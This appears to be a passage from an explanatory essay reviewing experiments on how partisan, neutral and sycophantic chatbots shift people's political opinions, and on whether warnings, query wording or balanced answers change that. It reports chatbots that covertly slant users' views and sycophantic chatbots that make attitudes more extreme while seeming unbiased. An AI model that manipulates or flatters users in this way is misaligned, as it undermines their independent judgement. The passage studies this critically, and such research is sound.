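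In the first task, participants rated their opinions of obscure policies before and after learning about them. Some were policies that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. On these, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. The liberal chatbot cut those odds by more than half among Republicans. On policies that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds by about four in both parties.

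The liberal chatbot had no measurable effect on opinions about the policies that liberals support, apparently because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in both parties to the left. The neutral chatbot had refused to take a stance on 76 percent of the statements in a political test. So a default chatbot can decline to take sides and still change what people think of a policy they know little about.

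In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. The chatbot commented on their first allocation, and they discussed it with the chatbot before submitting a final version. The figures are average changes in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
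|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some change would have happened with any chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, Democrats changed their spending significantly on education and veterans, and Republicans did so on education and public safety. The other differences could be due to chance.

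The chatbots seem to have influenced participants mainly through framing. GPT-4's labels for the budget conversations showed no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Many participants also invited influence in this task, with 48 percent asking the chatbot for its opinion. Only about 6 percent did so when learning about the obscure policies. Most began that task with a "What is...?" question and still got a slanted answer.

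After the tasks, 54 percent of the people who had talked to a partisan chatbot correctly said it was biased. They had shifted about as much as those who hadn't noticed. People who reported knowing more about AI than average shifted somewhat less in a few comparisons. Fisher and colleagues regard both results as correlations that need further testing.

### A warning before the conversation

Labelling a perspective might protect readers even if noticing a slant does not. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a warning helped people resist persuasion. Each of their 2,144 US participants held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that limits on rent increases improve the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three exchanges with each participant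 and was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, participants saw a blank screen or one of three messages. Agreement with the mistaken belief was measured from 0 to 4.

| Message | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI systems may have biases of some kind | about the same | none detected |
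| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party's side | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive | 0.86 | 28% |

The strongest warning message included a photograph of Sam Altman with either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever belonged to the opposing party. It also made people less likely to give up their belief entirely. Of those who saw it, 22.1 percent did so, compared with 34.4 percent of those who saw no message.

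ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so the warning worked by changing how people responded to ChatGPT. In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more but were not noticeably more dismissive. The warning's effect did not differ significantly between strong and weak partisans, or between people who trusted AI and people who didn't.

### Why noticing failed and warning worked

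The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned warnings at random, while Fisher and colleagues compared people who noticed a slant with people who didn't, and those groups may have differed in other ways. Some people may have noticed because their chatbot's arguments were especially forceful, and that extra pressure could have hidden any benefit of noticing. Others may have noticed only when the researchers asked, after they had submitted their budgets.

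The side the chatbot took also matters. Everyone given a partisan warning was told that ChatGPT favoured their opponents, whereas about half of the partisan chatbots in the earlier study favoured the participant's own party. A Democrat who notices that a chatbot is liberal may see no reason to resist it. People may also be worse at noticing a slant they like. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet participants tended to view them as unbiased. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on attitudes, and participants viewed them as highly biased.

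Finally, the earlier study was probably too small to detect a partial benefit. Only 101 people noticed the slant, or about 25 for each combination of party and chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot added 5.5 points to veterans' services, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.0. If noticing the slant had cut that shift by 28 percent, it would have fallen by 1.5 points to 4.0, which is well within that interval.

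For labelled perspectives, this suggests that a label should name the direction of the slant. A tenant can probably argue with an answer more easily if it is labelled "From a free-market perspective" than if it comes with a notice that AI can be biased. But even with the strongest warning, 72 percent of the persuasive effect remained, so Hall's argument that people can discount a bias they know about is only partly right. A product label would also be milder than a message about Altman's political ties, so it might reduce persuasion less.

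Readers can also discount a framed answer too heavily. Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated readers remove only the predictable tilt, but the people DiGiuseppe and Robison warned gave less weight to arguments for a view that most economists hold. A tenant who reads a labelled free-market answer might likewise dismiss the 15 percent fall in rental housing along with the opinion that the city should let developers build. Warned participants were also less willing to use AI to challenge their views again, so an accusatory label could discourage people from reading the other side.

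Participants in the experiment were not told that ChatGPT favoured their own party, and they did not choose the perspective. A label such as "tenants' rights" might make a tenant trust the answer more, because she can see that the author is on her side. The 28 percent figure applies best to people who read an opponent's perspective, and is weak evidence about people who have chosen to read their own.

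### Slanted information and a flattering tone

A flattering assistant may also slant its information, which makes it hard to tell whether the flattery or the slant changes people's minds. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an August 2026 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, varied the two independently. Participants received information for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic.

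The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. This is relevant to companies' decision to offer settings for tone but not for values. A warm preset may do some harm to a reader's judgement, but what an answer includes appears to matter more, and a less warm tone would not make a one-sided account of rent caps more balanced.

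People who already knew of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the information and the tone, which fits Karell's reason for choosing obscure events. Participants who believed more strongly in the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people, were more susceptible to slanted information. Surprisingly, participants who trusted AI more were less susceptible. They may have used AI more and learned to check it, but the researchers did not assign people's levels of trust, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

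### When the question carries the frame

People can also slant an answer by how they ask for it. In an early experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024, *Generative Echo Chamber?*) assigned 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, using either a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. Each person's score was the percentage of their queries that fitted their existing view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone who made five queries, three for their side and two against, would score 20.

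The average score was 1.5 for the search engine, 15.0 for the chatbot, and 16.2 for a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. So the links did not make queries more balanced. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the queries even more one-sided.

This is better evidence that people look for agreement than that chatbots change their beliefs. Participants' attitudes did not change significantly in the first experiment, and their essays were equally one-sided in every group. However, chatbot users judged an opposing article more harshly afterwards. On a five-point scale, their agreement with an article on their own side was 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than with the opposing one, compared with a gap of 0.8 points for people who had used the search engine. The groups had only about 40 people each, and each person typed only three or four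 queries. The later studies of ChatGPT conversations found limited evidence of selective exposure in prompts that people wrote themselves.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly on less political subjects such as caffeine. People who thought caffeine was healthy tended to write search terms about its benefits. In the studies where participants were asked about their motives, only 5 to 11 percent said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

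The wording still affected what people believed afterwards. When people were randomly assigned to read ChatGPT's response to either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", the two groups' opinions of nuclear energy ended up half a standard deviation apart. This happened even though the responses mentioned the opposing view. In another study, 52 percent of Dutch students who searched Google for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for its risks.

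Asking people to correct for their own wording had limited success. A second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. Asking them beforehand to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs roughly halved the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Leung and Urminsky had more success when they changed the results. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer to the question as worded, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both had a limit of about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer had a more favourable view of ageing afterwards (3.98 against 3.40), and they rated the answers just as useful and relevant.

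The difference shows that people took in material they hadn't asked for, but not that their beliefs became more accurate. The researchers also didn't compare the two approaches on the same measure. In one study, they replaced people's own search terms with a balanced term. A measure of how strongly earlier beliefs predicted later ones fell only from 0.64 to 0.55. They expect less benefit on polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds.

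The results favour a broad default answer. A tenant who types "Why do landlords get away with this?" may want an explanation more than a case against landlords, and she would probably find a balanced answer just as useful. With a menu of perspectives, she would have to notice the slant in her wording and ask for another side, and people made that kind of correction only partly when prompted. But these findings don't justify giving a balanced answer to someone who has explicitly asked for one side. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84 percent were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though they might not use it.

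### Readers who choose

In the experiments on slanted text and chatbots, the researchers randomly assigned each person a slant. This ensures that the groups start out alike, so any later difference comes from the slant. But the measured effect is an average that includes many people who would never have chosen that slant, and the effect on those who would may be larger or smaller.

Letting readers choose a slant could increase or reduce polarization, depending on which slant each group chooses. Suppose they respond as readers of the same ideology did in Shu and colleagues' study, which assigned the summaries. If liberals all chose the liberal summaries and conservatives the conservative ones, the gap between the two groups would be 0.38 points wider than if everyone read Wikipedia. If each group chose the other side's summaries, conservatives would move 0.19 points to the left and liberals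 would hardly move, so the gap would narrow by 0.19 points.

Researchers on partisan media have faced this problem for longer. If they assign people to watch Fox News, they learn what the channel does to people who may never watch it. If they let people choose, they can't tell whether Fox News changed its viewers' opinions or attracted viewers who already held them. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, combined the two approaches in three steps:

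1. All participants said whether they would prefer to read a story from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network, which was included as entertainment.
2. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to one of the three and let the rest choose.
3. Everyone answered questions about the subject of the partisan stories, the legalisation of marijuana.

The researchers used the assigned group to measure how a story affects people with each preference, and the free-choice group to check whether people pick what they said they would. They could then calculate how far any mismatch might distort their results. The Fox News story opposed legalisation and the MSNBC story supported it, but the two were otherwise nearly identical.

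The partisan stories had the most influence on people who would have chosen entertainment. A single story shifted their attitudes by up to nearly half the existing gap between people who preferred Fox News and people who preferred MSNBC. People who preferred partisan news changed less, though a story from the opposing side could sometimes bring the two groups closer together. The researchers found similar patterns on three other topics.

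If chatbots work the same way, a slanted perspective would have less effect on the people who request it than on people who would never have asked. The calculation from Shu and colleagues' results could then overestimate the polarization from a menu, because conservatives who would choose a conservative summary may be harder to move than conservatives in general. The default would also be more worrying, because it reaches everybody who asks about rents without wanting a political argument. But a chatbot, unlike a news story, answers objections, and its users may not recognise its default as partisan the way they do Fox News.

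In the experiment on AI advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants could choose whether to consult an AI. They did not prefer more sycophantic AI, and they were not more likely to seek its advice on tasks where it was more polarizing. This counts against the fear that people will seek out whatever polarizes them most. However, choosing whether to consult an AI is different from choosing its politics, and none of these studies gave people a choice of perspectives and then measured their beliefs.

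Most of the measurements also came from American participants within minutes of reading. Non-American exceptions include the Dutch students and the 2,858 UK trial participants in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), though that paper's results concern knowledge, not opinions. "Liberal" and "conservative" divide Americans more neatly than they divide voters in countries with many parties.

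A saved perspective might shape the answers a user gets for months, and none of the experiments on slanted answers lasted long enough to test the effect of this. The small shifts that Shu and colleagues found could add up over hundreds of questions, as Karell thinks possible, or each could fade before the next conversation. People might also learn to allow for a familiar slant, as some newspaper readers do.
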